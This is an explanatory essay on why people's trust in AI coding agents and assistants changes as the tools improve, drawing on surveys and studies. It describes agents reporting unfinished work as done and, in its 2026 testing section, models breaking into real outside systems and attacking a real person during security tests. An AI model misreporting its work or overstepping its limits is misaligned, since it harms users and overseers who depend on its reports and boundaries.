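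How far her trust falls depends on what she learns from the mistake. Like the people who saw an automated aid fail at easy searches, she may start to doubt the tool on difficult tasks too. If she concludes only that it is bad at counting objects in pictures, she will lose trust only in its counting. Kelly and colleagues expect inconsistent performance to confuse people about where models are worth using, which would make such a narrow conclusion harder to reach. When a model answers one question correctly and gets a near-copy wrong, she has no obvious way to tell which questions it will get wrong.

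### Mistakes can take longer to find

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66 percent of developers complained about AI answers that were "almost right, but not quite", according to The Decoder. The survey section that ADTmag quotes lists 45.2 percent as saying that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Stack Overflow swapped the figures in its own announcement, with 45 percent frustrated by almost-right answers and 66 percent spending more time fixing them. Either way, both complaints were common among people who used the models of mid-2025.

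As AI tools improve, their obvious mistakes tend to disappear first, because those are the easiest for the makers to find and correct. The remaining mistakes are also harder for users to notice. For example, code that is almost right may run, pass a quick test and fail only when a customer enters an unusual date.

At first, this makes people more trusting. Suppose an old agent fails on 10 of every 100 tasks and its user notices three quarters of the failures, or 7.5. A new agent fails on only 5, and she notices a quarter of those, or 1.25. If she still weighs a failure twice as heavily as a success, her trust settles at about 0.98, slightly above the new agent's true reliability of 0.95.

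Her trust may drop sharply later, when she discovers one of the hidden errors. She learns from a crash that one piece of work was bad. If she finds a flaw that survived her review for three months, she also learns that her review does not catch that kind of flaw, so any change she approved in the meantime could contain another. She then has reason to trust the agent less on all work she checked the same way. Her trust need not change where she has a better check, such as a thorough set of tests.

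Checking also finds fewer errors per hour as a tool improves. If the developer spends 6 minutes reading each change, 100 changes take her 10 hours. When 10 of them contain an error and she finds them all, she spends one hour per error. When a better agent makes only 2 errors, the same careful reading takes five hours per error. If she also gives the new agent larger tasks, and each change takes twice as long to read, she spends ten hours per error. She may then stop reading, which can lead to complacency, or she may resent a tool that leaves her spending most of her time reading.

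Developers' accounts suggest that checking AI output has become a large part of their work. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026), based on a survey of more than 1,100 developers, describes verification as a new bottleneck. Sonar sells tools that check code, so it has an interest in that conclusion. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year. Engineering leaders also reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

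Neither survey measured how long reviews took. Developers may report saving less time than last year because they now compare AI with last year's AI, or because different people responded. Some correction also happens after review. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes studies in which developers who used AI released more software but worked longer hours and fixed problems after the code was in use.

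In October 2026, OpenAI published a set of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts that day. Writing a plus in place of a minus is a small mistake, but a reader has to follow the argument closely to find it, and a weaker model would not have produced an argument that anyone needed to follow.

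### Agents can report unfinished work as done

A tool that completes a line of code doesn't describe what it did, because the user can see the line. An agent that works alone for an hour usually ends with a summary, and the user often decides from the summary whether to look further. The agent can therefore fail in a new way, by leaving part of the task undone and still reporting success.

An agent that finishes more tasks can give less trustworthy reports. For example, an old agent might complete 80 of 100 tasks, admit failure on 19 and wrongly report one as done. Of its 81 reports of success, 99 percent are true. A new agent might complete 90 tasks, admit failure on 4 and wrongly report 6 as done. Only 94 percent of its 96 reports of success are true. Its user gets more finished work, but she also runs into six false reports of success instead of one, and she can't tell from the reports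 which six tasks to check.

These numbers are invented, and a new agent could just as well report its work more accurately than the old one. There is better evidence for a milder problem, which is that code can work and still not be ready to use. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents of early 2025 often wrote code that did what it should but that developers could not easily use because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. If such an agent had said that the feature worked, it would have been right, but the developer would still have had to fix the code before using it. METR studied the code, not the agents' reports, and today's agents are much more capable.

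False reports threaten trust more broadly than ordinary mistakes do. A bug in database code gives the user reason to doubt the agent's database code, while a false summary gives her reason to doubt its summaries, which she depends on for every kind of task she doesn't inspect herself. In Lee and See's terms, a false summary damages her trust in the agent's process as well as its performance. The damage should be smallest where she has other evidence, for example when she runs the tests herself.

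### New releases make old experience unreliable

Heavy users learn through practice which tasks suit a tool, and a new release can make some of that knowledge wrong. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, described two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, as an "inflection point". By his account, the models were only slightly better, but that was enough to make many much harder coding problems solvable. A developer who had reasonably concluded in autumn 2025 that agents could not handle such problems would have been undertrusting them by the new year, and would have found out only by trying again.

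In the trust model, a long record can keep a user's trust low after a tool improves. The developer in the earlier example had given an agent 1,000 tasks, of which 90 percent succeeded, and her trust stood at 0.82. If the maker then replaces the underlying model with one that succeeds 99 percent of the time, another 100 tasks, with 99 successes and one failure, raise her trust only to 0.83. A newcomer who starts at 0.95 and sees the same 100 results reaches 0.98. The experienced user trusts the agent much less than the newcomer because she still counts failures by a model she no longer uses.

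Real users may discount their old experience when they hear of a new release, and they would be right to if the release changed how the tool handles the tasks they care about. How much to discount is hard to judge, because a product's name often stays the same and several parts of it may change at once. OpenAI researchers who worked with agents all day, for example, had to judge a tool that was changing within weeks. EconoTimes reported that the value of the median researcher's daily agent use there rose 62 percent between September and October 2026, and that the company's list of possible reasons included more expensive models, changes in how models behave and changes to the surrounding software.

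A release can also make a tool better on average but worse at one task. If its success rate on a developer's most common task drops from 98 to 90 percent, she sees five times as many failures on that task. She may also take longer to notice them, because she stopped checking that work closely when the old version did it well. Occasional users have fewer settled habits that a release could disrupt.

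After a new release, a sensible user is less certain about everything the tool does until a few trials show what has changed. This uncertainty is different from low trust. She may expect the new version to do better and still check its first twenty changes closely, because her estimate could be too high or too low.

### When improvement wins

For many users, better tools do mean fewer problems. Anthropic found that its own employees stepped in less often per session as Claude Code improved on their hardest tasks. OpenAI's November figures, as reported by EconoTimes, are consistent with this. Agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent.

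Those figures allow a rough test of the argument about harder work. A researcher who delegated two-to-four-hour tasks in March would have seen 23 percent succeed unaided. If she had doubled the length of all her tasks by October, 35 percent would have succeeded, because the agents had improved enough to outweigh the change. Her success rate would have fallen only if she had started with much easier tasks, on which agents already did well in March.

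OpenAI cautioned that better models are not the only possible explanation, because researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. They may have become better at picking tasks that suit agents. If so, experience reduced the failures they saw, whereas the developer who raised her share of long tasks saw more. Both can happen in the same office if one person gives agents harder work while another stops giving them work they always fail at.

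A fall in interventions is also weak evidence about trust. A researcher who runs four agents at once has less time to interrupt any of them, and The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four on an average day. But researchers also asked other people for help less often. OpenAI reported in September that attendance had fallen at several teams' sessions for helping researchers troubleshoot experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. Requests for help in one of the main internal channels also fell. Researchers probably wouldn't have asked colleagues less often if the agents had kept giving them bad advice.

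As a tool improves, its users should be most likely to see fewer failures if their work stays the same and errors are easy to spot. A developer who uses an agent only to update old code to a new version of a programming language has no harder tasks to move on to, and a failed update usually produces an error at once, so she sees fewer failures as the agent improves.

The shift to harder work can also stop raising the failure rate. In the invented example, suppose a third version of the agent succeeds on 99 percent of short tasks and 90 percent of long ones, and the developer raises the share of long tasks again, to 80 percent. Now 8.2 percent of her tasks fail, a smaller share than at the beginning, even though she gives the agent eight times as many long tasks. She would see failures rise again only if she began to delegate even harder work, such as a project that lasts a week.

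More failures don't necessarily make a tool less valuable to its users. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most capable agents. Yet in interviews, researchers at the company criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

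## How greater power leads people to restrict a tool they value

A developer can think more highly of her AI agent every month and still take permissions away from it, because a single mistake could now do more harm. When her AI tool could only suggest a line of code, she could delete a bad suggestion in a few seconds. An agent that can change a live database could destroy her employer's customer records just as quickly.

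### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, name three qualities that make people trustworthy at work. Ability is skill in a particular area, so a good analyst may still be the wrong person to call an important customer. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who is trusting, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. (Lee and See's performance, process and purpose cover similar ground for machines.)

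These qualities can vary separately. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee who is considering a manager as a mentor. The manager is highly able and honest but has no particular attachment to the employee. If the employee admits a mistake, the manager might use it to help the company at the employee's expense. Further proof of the manager's ability would not remove this worry and could increase it, because a manager with more influence can do more damage to a career.

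One definition of trust covers only a party that seems to act with a will of its own, and an AI agent may have no intentions. Its user can still ask similar questions, such as whether the maker trained the agent to serve her or to sell her more of the maker's services, and whether the agent will stay within the limits she sets when breaking them would finish the job sooner.

Completing 100 tasks as instructed is some evidence that an agent will follow the next instruction. But if the agent never had a chance to save time by breaking a rule, its record doesn't show what it would do if it had one. A more capable agent is also likely to find more of these chances.

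Older research on persuasion also separated skill from motive. Mayer and colleagues describe studies at Yale by Hovland, Janis and Kelley (1953), in which a speaker's credibility depended on both expertise and whether the speaker had a reason to lie. An expert with a reason to lie is arguably more worrying than a novice with the same reason, because listeners are less likely to catch the expert's lies.

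In Mayer and colleagues' model, people compare their trust in someone with the risk they see in the situation, which covers everything at stake apart from that person's character. They go ahead only if their trust is greater. Suppose an upgrade raises a developer's trust in an agent from 6 to 7 on some scale, but also lets the agent deploy code to customers, which raises the risk she sees from 5 to 8. She would have let the old agent work alone but won't let the new one, even though she trusts it more.

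### A lower error rate with a higher expected loss

Suppose an assistant that only suggests code errs on 2 percent of tasks, and each error costs $500. Its expected loss is 0.02 × $500, or $10 per task. An agent with access to a company's live systems errs on only 0.5 percent of tasks, but each error costs $50,000, so its expected loss is 0.005 × $50,000, or $250 per task. The agent makes a quarter as many errors, but its expected loss is 25 times as large. To match the assistant's $10, it would have to err only once in 5,000 tasks.

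The user could go back to the assistant, but if the agent does much more useful work, she may do better to keep it and limit the harm it can do. Suppose a sandbox keeps the agent away from live systems, which cuts the cost of an error to $1,000 but makes the agent less useful.

| Per task | Assistant | Agent without limits | Agent in a sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the work | $20 | $100 | $70 |
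| Chance of an error | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Cost of an error | $500 | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss | $10 | $250 | $5 |
| Value minus expected loss | $10 | −$150 | $65 |

She gives up $30 of value on every task and still gains more than six times what she would from the assistant. If the agent's work inside the sandbox were worth only $12 to her, she would have little reason to use it.

Similar reasoning applies to approvals. If checking a task takes $12 of the user's time, checking the assistant's work is never worth it, because catching every error would save only $10. On the unrestricted agent's work, a check that caught 80 percent of errors would save $200. A user may therefore be right to read every action of her best tool while approving a worse tool's output without checking it.

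In the example, every error does the full damage, but real errors vary in severity. If only one in 100 of the agent's errors cost $50,000 and the others cost $100, its expected loss would be about $3 per task, less than the assistant's. A large company might then remove the limits. A freelancer might keep them, because over 1,000 tasks she would have about a 5 percent chance of losing $50,000 at least once, which could ruin her.

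Even heavy users can't easily learn from experience that the limits are unnecessary. An agent that errs on 0.5 percent of tasks has a 37 percent chance of completing 200 in a row without an error. A user would need to see about 15,000 tasks without an error to be reasonably sure that the agent errs less than once in 5,000, which would take 300 working days at 50 tasks a day. A sandbox also makes the record less informative, because an agent that can't reach a database shows little about what it would do with access. Mayer and colleagues point out that strong controls can keep trust from developing, because people may credit good behaviour to the controls.

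### Autonomous machines and the feeling of threat

People may also want to limit powerful machines without calculating an expected loss. For *Can we control it?* (2017), Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck showed people in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. The first group found robots in general more threatening, viewed them more negatively and was more opposed to robotics research.

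Złotowski and colleagues measured realistic threats, which concern jobs, resources and safety, and identity threats, which concern what makes humans distinctive. Both helped explain the negative attitudes and the opposition to research, but realistic threats were often the stronger explanation. That fits the arithmetic above, since people seem to have been thinking largely about what they could lose.

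The experiment did not separate power from disobedience. A robot that can ignore commands differs from an obedient one in integrity as much as in ability, and a very capable robot that always obeyed might not have worried anyone. The viewers were also judging robots in a video, and someone who opposes robotics research in a survey might still be glad to have a robot that does her cleaning.

*Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019) also examined people's sense of control, in a laboratory study where 125 people met a virtual-reality character that they believed to be a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Their sense of control in the situation and their views about human uniqueness predicted how threatened they felt, and those who felt more threatened were also more averse to the system. These are correlations, so disliking the system from the start may have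 made people feel less in control.

Grundke tested a more extreme ability in two online experiments with 335 and 536 people. Robots that could read human minds made people uneasy, while robots that could read emotions, as people do with each other, provoked less aversion. Greater power could explain the difference, but mind reading is also stranger than reading emotions and invades privacy more. An agent that writes excellent code is neither strange nor invasive in these ways. The experiments support a link between autonomy and unease better than one between skill and unease.

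### How technologists limit their agents

Restricting agents too much would make them less useful to the developers who use them at work. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals from late April 2026. Of these, 59 percent used agents at work, up from 31 percent in the 2025 survey, and daily use rose from 14 to 37 percent. Yet 63 percent rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60 percent blocked them from making system changes without approval.

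The actual rise in use may be larger or smaller than the difference between these figures, because the 2025 figure comes from the much bigger annual survey, which had different respondents. There are no earlier figures for the two restrictions, so the survey shows that wide use and tight limits coexist, but not that developers tightened the limits as agents improved.

Stack Overflow did not break the two restrictions down by how often people used agents, but the totals allow a rough minimum. Daily users made up about 63 percent of agent users. If Stack Overflow asked only agent users about autonomy, at least 41 percent of daily users must have kept agents under supervision, even if every less frequent user did too. If it also asked people who didn't use agents, the totals don't establish a minimum.

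In other answers, daily users in the five most common job roles were somewhat less concerned about agents. Across all respondents, the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57 to 47 percent in a year, and the share who said the same about security fell from 56 to 44 percent. If developers restrict agents because they find them more powerful each year, we might have expected security concerns to rise.

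Software architects are an exception. Fifty-two percent were daily users, one of the highest shares of any group, but Stack Overflow found them more sensitive than others to problems with accuracy and security. Architects design whole systems and may have to deal with the consequences when an agent damages one. A person's caution may therefore depend more on what she stands to lose than on how much she uses the tool.

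### What happened in tests in 2026

In 2026, people who build and test AI systems had specific reasons to want limits on them. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

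*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's investigation of a separate incident from its own testing. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it frequently said that such an attack would be harmful. Greater knowledge would not solve that problem, because the model failed to act on what it already knew. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the failure resembles a lack of integrity.

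OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company has since resumed frontier training without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI kept the models that its own researchers rely on all day but restricted what they could reach, as the user with the sandbox did.

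These incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would do something similar, because the testers had asked models to hack and, in the British case, had switched off the usual cyber safeguards. They are better evidence of how much damage is possible. Someone estimating an expected loss therefore has more reason to raise their estimate of how harmful the worst error would be than their estimate of how likely it is.

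### What the public wants AI to decide

Most Americans want limits on AI, including many who use it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, of whom 72 percent had used at least one major AI tool and 27 percent used AI every day. Fewer than one in ten would let it decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. More would accept it as an assistant in these decisions, for example 34 percent for hiring and 26 percent for parole.

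People may give these answers without doubting the AI's accuracy. A person may believe an AI would predict reoffending better than a parole board and still want someone she can hold responsible for the decision. Such decisions also affect people who did not choose the tool, whereas a developer who lets an agent edit her own code mostly risks her own time.

Polling on the speed of AI development shows a similar pattern. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the US government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of respondents in the same poll thought AI was developing too fast, while 27 percent thought the pace was about right.

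Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) comes closer to separating ability from the other grounds for trust. In February, 61 percent of chatbot users said chatbots helped their productivity, and 9 percent said chatbots hurt it. But 59 percent of all adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Unless nearly all the doubters are non-users, some people must find the tools useful but doubt the companies behind them, though the published totals don't show how many.

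The best comparison between users and non-users comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. It defined "heavy" users as people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, which is a looser standard than using it for hours a day.

| Opinion | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
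| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Its impact on education will be negative | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Its impact on jobs will be negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Its impact on privacy and data security will be negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users were much more optimistic than non-users about AI's overall effect and its effect on education, where many of them may have seen it help. They were just as pessimistic as non-users about jobs and privacy. They were eight percentage points less likely to want more regulation, but by a rough calculation, sampling error alone could produce that gap. Almost two thirds of heavy users thought the government had done too little, although fewer than a third expected AI to be bad for the country.

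Worry about AI is nearly as common among daily users as among other adults. Rutgers found that 48 percent of daily users were worried, compared with half of all adults. Daily users were 27 percent of the public, so about 51 percent of other adults must have been worried, only three points more. Rutgers recruited respondents online without random sampling, so a gap that small may not reflect a real difference.

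### Whether familiarity reduces fear

Other surveys suggest that people become more comfortable with AI as they use it. In a November 2025 survey covered in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 80 percent of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in the information it gave, compared with 20 percent of people who had never used it. Two thirds of daily users thought AI would make society better, compared with 19 percent of those who had never used it.

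NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but distrust can also keep people from using AI. In Pew's survey, 45 percent of adults who did not use chatbots said a major reason was that they distrusted the chatbots' accuracy. So at least some of the difference in trust between users and non-users existed before the users started.

Americans' opinion of AI has not improved as its use has spread, though we might expect it to if use made people much less fearful. NORC found that daily personal use rose from 15 to 21 percent between April and November 2025, while the share of adults who expected AI to make society worse was 51 percent in August and 54 percent in November. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 50 percent a year earlier. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)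 reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative. Familiarity could still have reassured new users if bad news about AI worried everyone at the same time.

Age also complicates the pattern. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI but are more likely than older people to expect it to harm society and themselves. This shows that a group can use AI a lot without becoming comfortable about where it is going. It does not show that using AI made young people pessimistic, since they may have more to fear from it in the job market.

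The gap between users and everyone else varies widely between polls. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) focuses on the 18 percent of Americans who used AI several times a day. Two thirds of them supported a local AI data centre, while only 17 percent of heavy users in the Annenberg survey supported new data centres in their area. The definitions of a heavy user differ, and the Washington AI Network also asked about local benefits such as lower electricity bills. AI companies helped sponsor the gala where the network presented its findings.

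In the same poll, 58 percent of the heaviest users had acted on AI advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere, compared with about a quarter of all adults. But 34 percent of daily users said they always checked AI answers against another source, more than twice the share among Americans overall. Familiarity may have led some daily users to stop checking but left others checking everything.

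### Power, incidents, employers' rules and defaults

The incidents of 2026 can't be the main reason people wanted limits, because most of the evidence is older. Stack Overflow ran its survey in April, and Rutgers finished its own on August 1, two days after Anthropic's first disclosure. In February, 63 percent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In September, after several incidents had become public, AP-NORC's figure was 64 percent. Pew also offered a "not sure" option, which 16 percent chose. Excluding those respondents, its figure would have been 75 percent, so the two polls provide no evidence that the incidents raised public concern about speed. The incidents may have mattered more to specialists who followed the details.

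Employers' rules are harder to rule out. Stack Overflow writes that its respondents "block" agents from making unapproved changes, but SecurityBrief's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) describes the same answers as limits set by organisations. Both could be right, since a developer whose employer requires approvals would probably answer yes. Employers may set such rules in response to an agent's power, but that is their judgement, and the developer might prefer to let the agent run. Some developers may also have answered yes because they kept their tool's default approval settings.

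People may also restrict more powerful tools only because those tools come with more access. A simple script with an administrator's password can delete a company's records, but even a very capable agent can do little direct damage without access to files or the internet. Users who are worried about damage would limit the agent's access and keep the best model they can get, while users who are alarmed by skill itself would be uneasy even when the agent has no access, and some might choose a weaker model.

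An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give professional developers agents with the same error rate, tell half the developers that their agent is unusually capable, and independently vary whether it works on a disposable copy or a live system. All the developers would start with the same permissions and could change them freely, with no employer's rule to follow. If those told their agent was unusually capable restricted it more even on the disposable copy, perceived power alone would be enough to cause restriction. If only access to the live system made a difference, the developers would be reacting to what they could lose. Złotowski and colleagues came closest to such a test, but they varied obedience together with autonomy and asked for opinions about robots, not decisions about a tool people needed for work.

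## Whether lower trust is more accurate

A developer may restrict an agent because of what it could destroy, without expecting it to make many mistakes. If she comes to expect more mistakes, she may have learned something about the tool, or she may only be disappointed. A survey would record the same lower opinion either way. To tell the two apart, someone has to compare how often she expects the tool to make mistakes with how often it does.

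### Comparing trust with results, task by task

To test her own trust, a user can write down how likely she thinks each piece of work is to be correct, then check it. After a few dozen tasks of one kind, she can compare her average estimate with the share that turned out right.

Suppose a developer expects an agent to succeed on 80 percent of tasks of any kind. It actually succeeds on 95 percent of small bug fixes and 65 percent of database changes. If she gives it equal numbers of each, her overall estimate is right, but she is 15 points off on both kinds of work. She would discover those errors only by comparing her estimate with the agent's results on each kind separately.

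A user can accurately estimate how often an AI tool is right on each kind of task and still not know which outputs to reject. If 65 percent of its database changes are correct, she could give every change a 65 percent chance of being correct and be perfectly calibrated, with no idea which ones are faulty.

### Two users who accept 70 outputs out of 100

Ruth and Dan each receive 100 outputs from the same agent, 80 of them correct. At first, each accepts 90 percent of the correct outputs and 90 percent of the wrong ones. A year later, both trust the agent less, and each accepts only 70 outputs out of 100.

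| | Both at first | Ruth after a year | Dan after a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct outputs accepted (of 80) | 72 | 68 | 56 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 18 | 2 | 14 |
| All outputs accepted | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are correct | 80% | 97% | 80% |
| Share of rejected outputs that are wrong | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Ruth's and Dan's overall trust has fallen equally, but only Ruth can tell good output from bad. She accepts 85 percent of the correct outputs and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Dan accepts 70 percent of each, so he would do as well by rejecting three outputs in ten at random. Compared with before, Dan rejects 16 more correct outputs and 4 more wrong ones, while Ruth rejects 4 more correct outputs and 16 more wrong ones.

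The agent is 80 percent reliable. If Ruth and Dan each say they trust 70 percent of its work, their overall estimates are both ten points too low. Someone who compared only those estimates with the agent's reliability would conclude that Ruth and Dan undertrust it equally.

Dan's caution could still be justified if accepting a wrong output did him more than four times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. But he should then reject everything, because one in five of the outputs he accepts is wrong and he has no way to lower that rate.

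Acceptance rates alone can't show whether a user is like Ruth or like Dan. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that workers used 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5 percent. Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing is not a direct measure of quality.

### What the person would have answered alone

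The example leaves out what Ruth knew before she saw the agent's work. If she had already worked out most of the 68 correct answers herself, her acceptance of them says little about how well she uses the agent. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. They ignore cases where the advice matches the first answer, because nobody can tell whom the person relied on. The remaining cases produce two measures:

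relative AI reliance = (times the person started wrong, got correct advice and adopted it) / (all times the person started wrong and got correct advice)

relative self-reliance = (times the person started right, got wrong advice and kept the right answer) / (all times the person started right and got wrong advice)

The scores for AI reliance and self-reliance both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge would score 1 on each. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never changes an answer scores the reverse. If a person's trust falls and her self-reliance score rises only as much as her AI reliance score drops, she is keeping her own answers more often but is no better at judging when to keep them.

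Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them. When the AI gave no explanations, people whose first answer was wrong switched to its correct advice 30 percent of the time on average (relative AI reliance). People whose first answer was right kept it despite wrong advice 72 percent of the time (relative self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues interpret the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. However, it also means that people gave up right answers for wrong advice 28 percent of the time, so they were almost as likely to change their minds when they shouldn't as when they should.

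When the AI highlighted the words its verdict was based on, people adopted correct advice 39 percent of the time and wrong advice 31 percent of the time. They were slightly better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, although the task was hard, and people working alone were right only about 55 percent of the time.

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised people's overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to the paper, these results should not be taken to mean that explanations helped anyone tell right advice from wrong. If most advice is correct, people can raise their overall score just by following more of it.

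These measures suit advice better than delegation. A developer who hands an agent a whole feature has no first answer of her own to compare with the result. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also finds little research on whether such measures are valid across different kinds of work. For agents, the counts in the table above may be the best available, as long as someone also checks the rejected outputs. These counts take longer to collect as tools improve. A user would need about 1,000 tasks to see 20 wrong outputs from an agent that is right 98 percent of the time.

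Asking people how much they trust a tool is no substitute for observing how they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they trusted and relied on an AI system explained about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed its advice. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying less on the system. "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," one participant said. Distrust may therefore lead people to the evidence they need to judge a tool well, but what they find when they check may also make them distrustful.

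### Frequent users who recognise AI-written text

The best evidence that heavy use can sharpen judgement concerns a different skill, recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to read English non-fiction articles and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. Four of the readers never used language models, or used them only for purposes other than writing. They attributed 57 percent of the AI-written articles to AI, but also about 52 percent of the human-written ones. Their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5.

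A fifth reader, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost always right. The researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who all did well. On average, the five frequent users identified 93 percent of the AI-written articles in the first set and rarely mistook human writing for AI writing. Across 300 articles, half of them AI-written, the five readers' majority vote was wrong once.

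Nobody trained these readers or told them which answers were wrong. They seem to have learned from their own work to recognise patterns in the models' writing, such as frequently used words and vaguely optimistic conclusions. The less experienced readers looked for the wrong signs and often attributed any unusual word or neutral tone to AI.

Five people are a small sample, and their skill may come partly from their work as editors and writers. Recognising AI-written text is different from recognising AI mistakes, since an AI-written article can be accurate. The study makes it plausible that a heavy user could learn to recognise a model's bad code, but it did not test that. The readers who used language models only for other purposes had not learned to recognise AI-written text, so a person who spends all day coding with AI may be no better than a newcomer at judging its legal advice.

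One of the five readers had caught between 87 and 100 percent of the AI-written articles in each of the first three sets. That reader caught 17 percent when the researchers switched to o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none when they also instructed it to write more like a human. Russell and colleagues found that this reader relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. The other four still caught at least 86 percent of the articles in each of the o1-pro sets, so the majority vote stayed nearly perfect. Without feedback, a heavy user in that one reader's position could keep trusting a method that had stopped working.

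### Knowing about AI and judging one's own work

Knowledge of AI does not necessarily improve people's judgement of the work they do with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7.

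The participants were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 82 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random from the same participant, the right one would have the higher confidence rating only about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

People who reported a better technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), and they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. This is weak evidence against the idea that expertise in AI makes people better judges of their own performance. The correlation accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in overestimation, and the questionnaire measured what people thought they knew about AI, not how much they used it. In *Teaching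 Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how they handled a language model's output or how well they did on a science task.

AI may not have caused the overestimation either. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues promised people a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. ChatGPT users got more answers right, but they overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions, about the same as the 3.9 for people without it.

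### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

People can use a tool for hours and still misjudge its effect, as a METR trial in early 2025 showed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

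Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had shortened them by 20 percent. The tasks had actually taken 19 percent longer with AI than they would have without it.

These developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. But they lacked a comparison, since nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without. A heavy user can therefore know a lot about a tool's mistakes and still be wrong about whether it helps her.

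Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, so most were not heavy users of that tool. But the researchers found no clear improvement during the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

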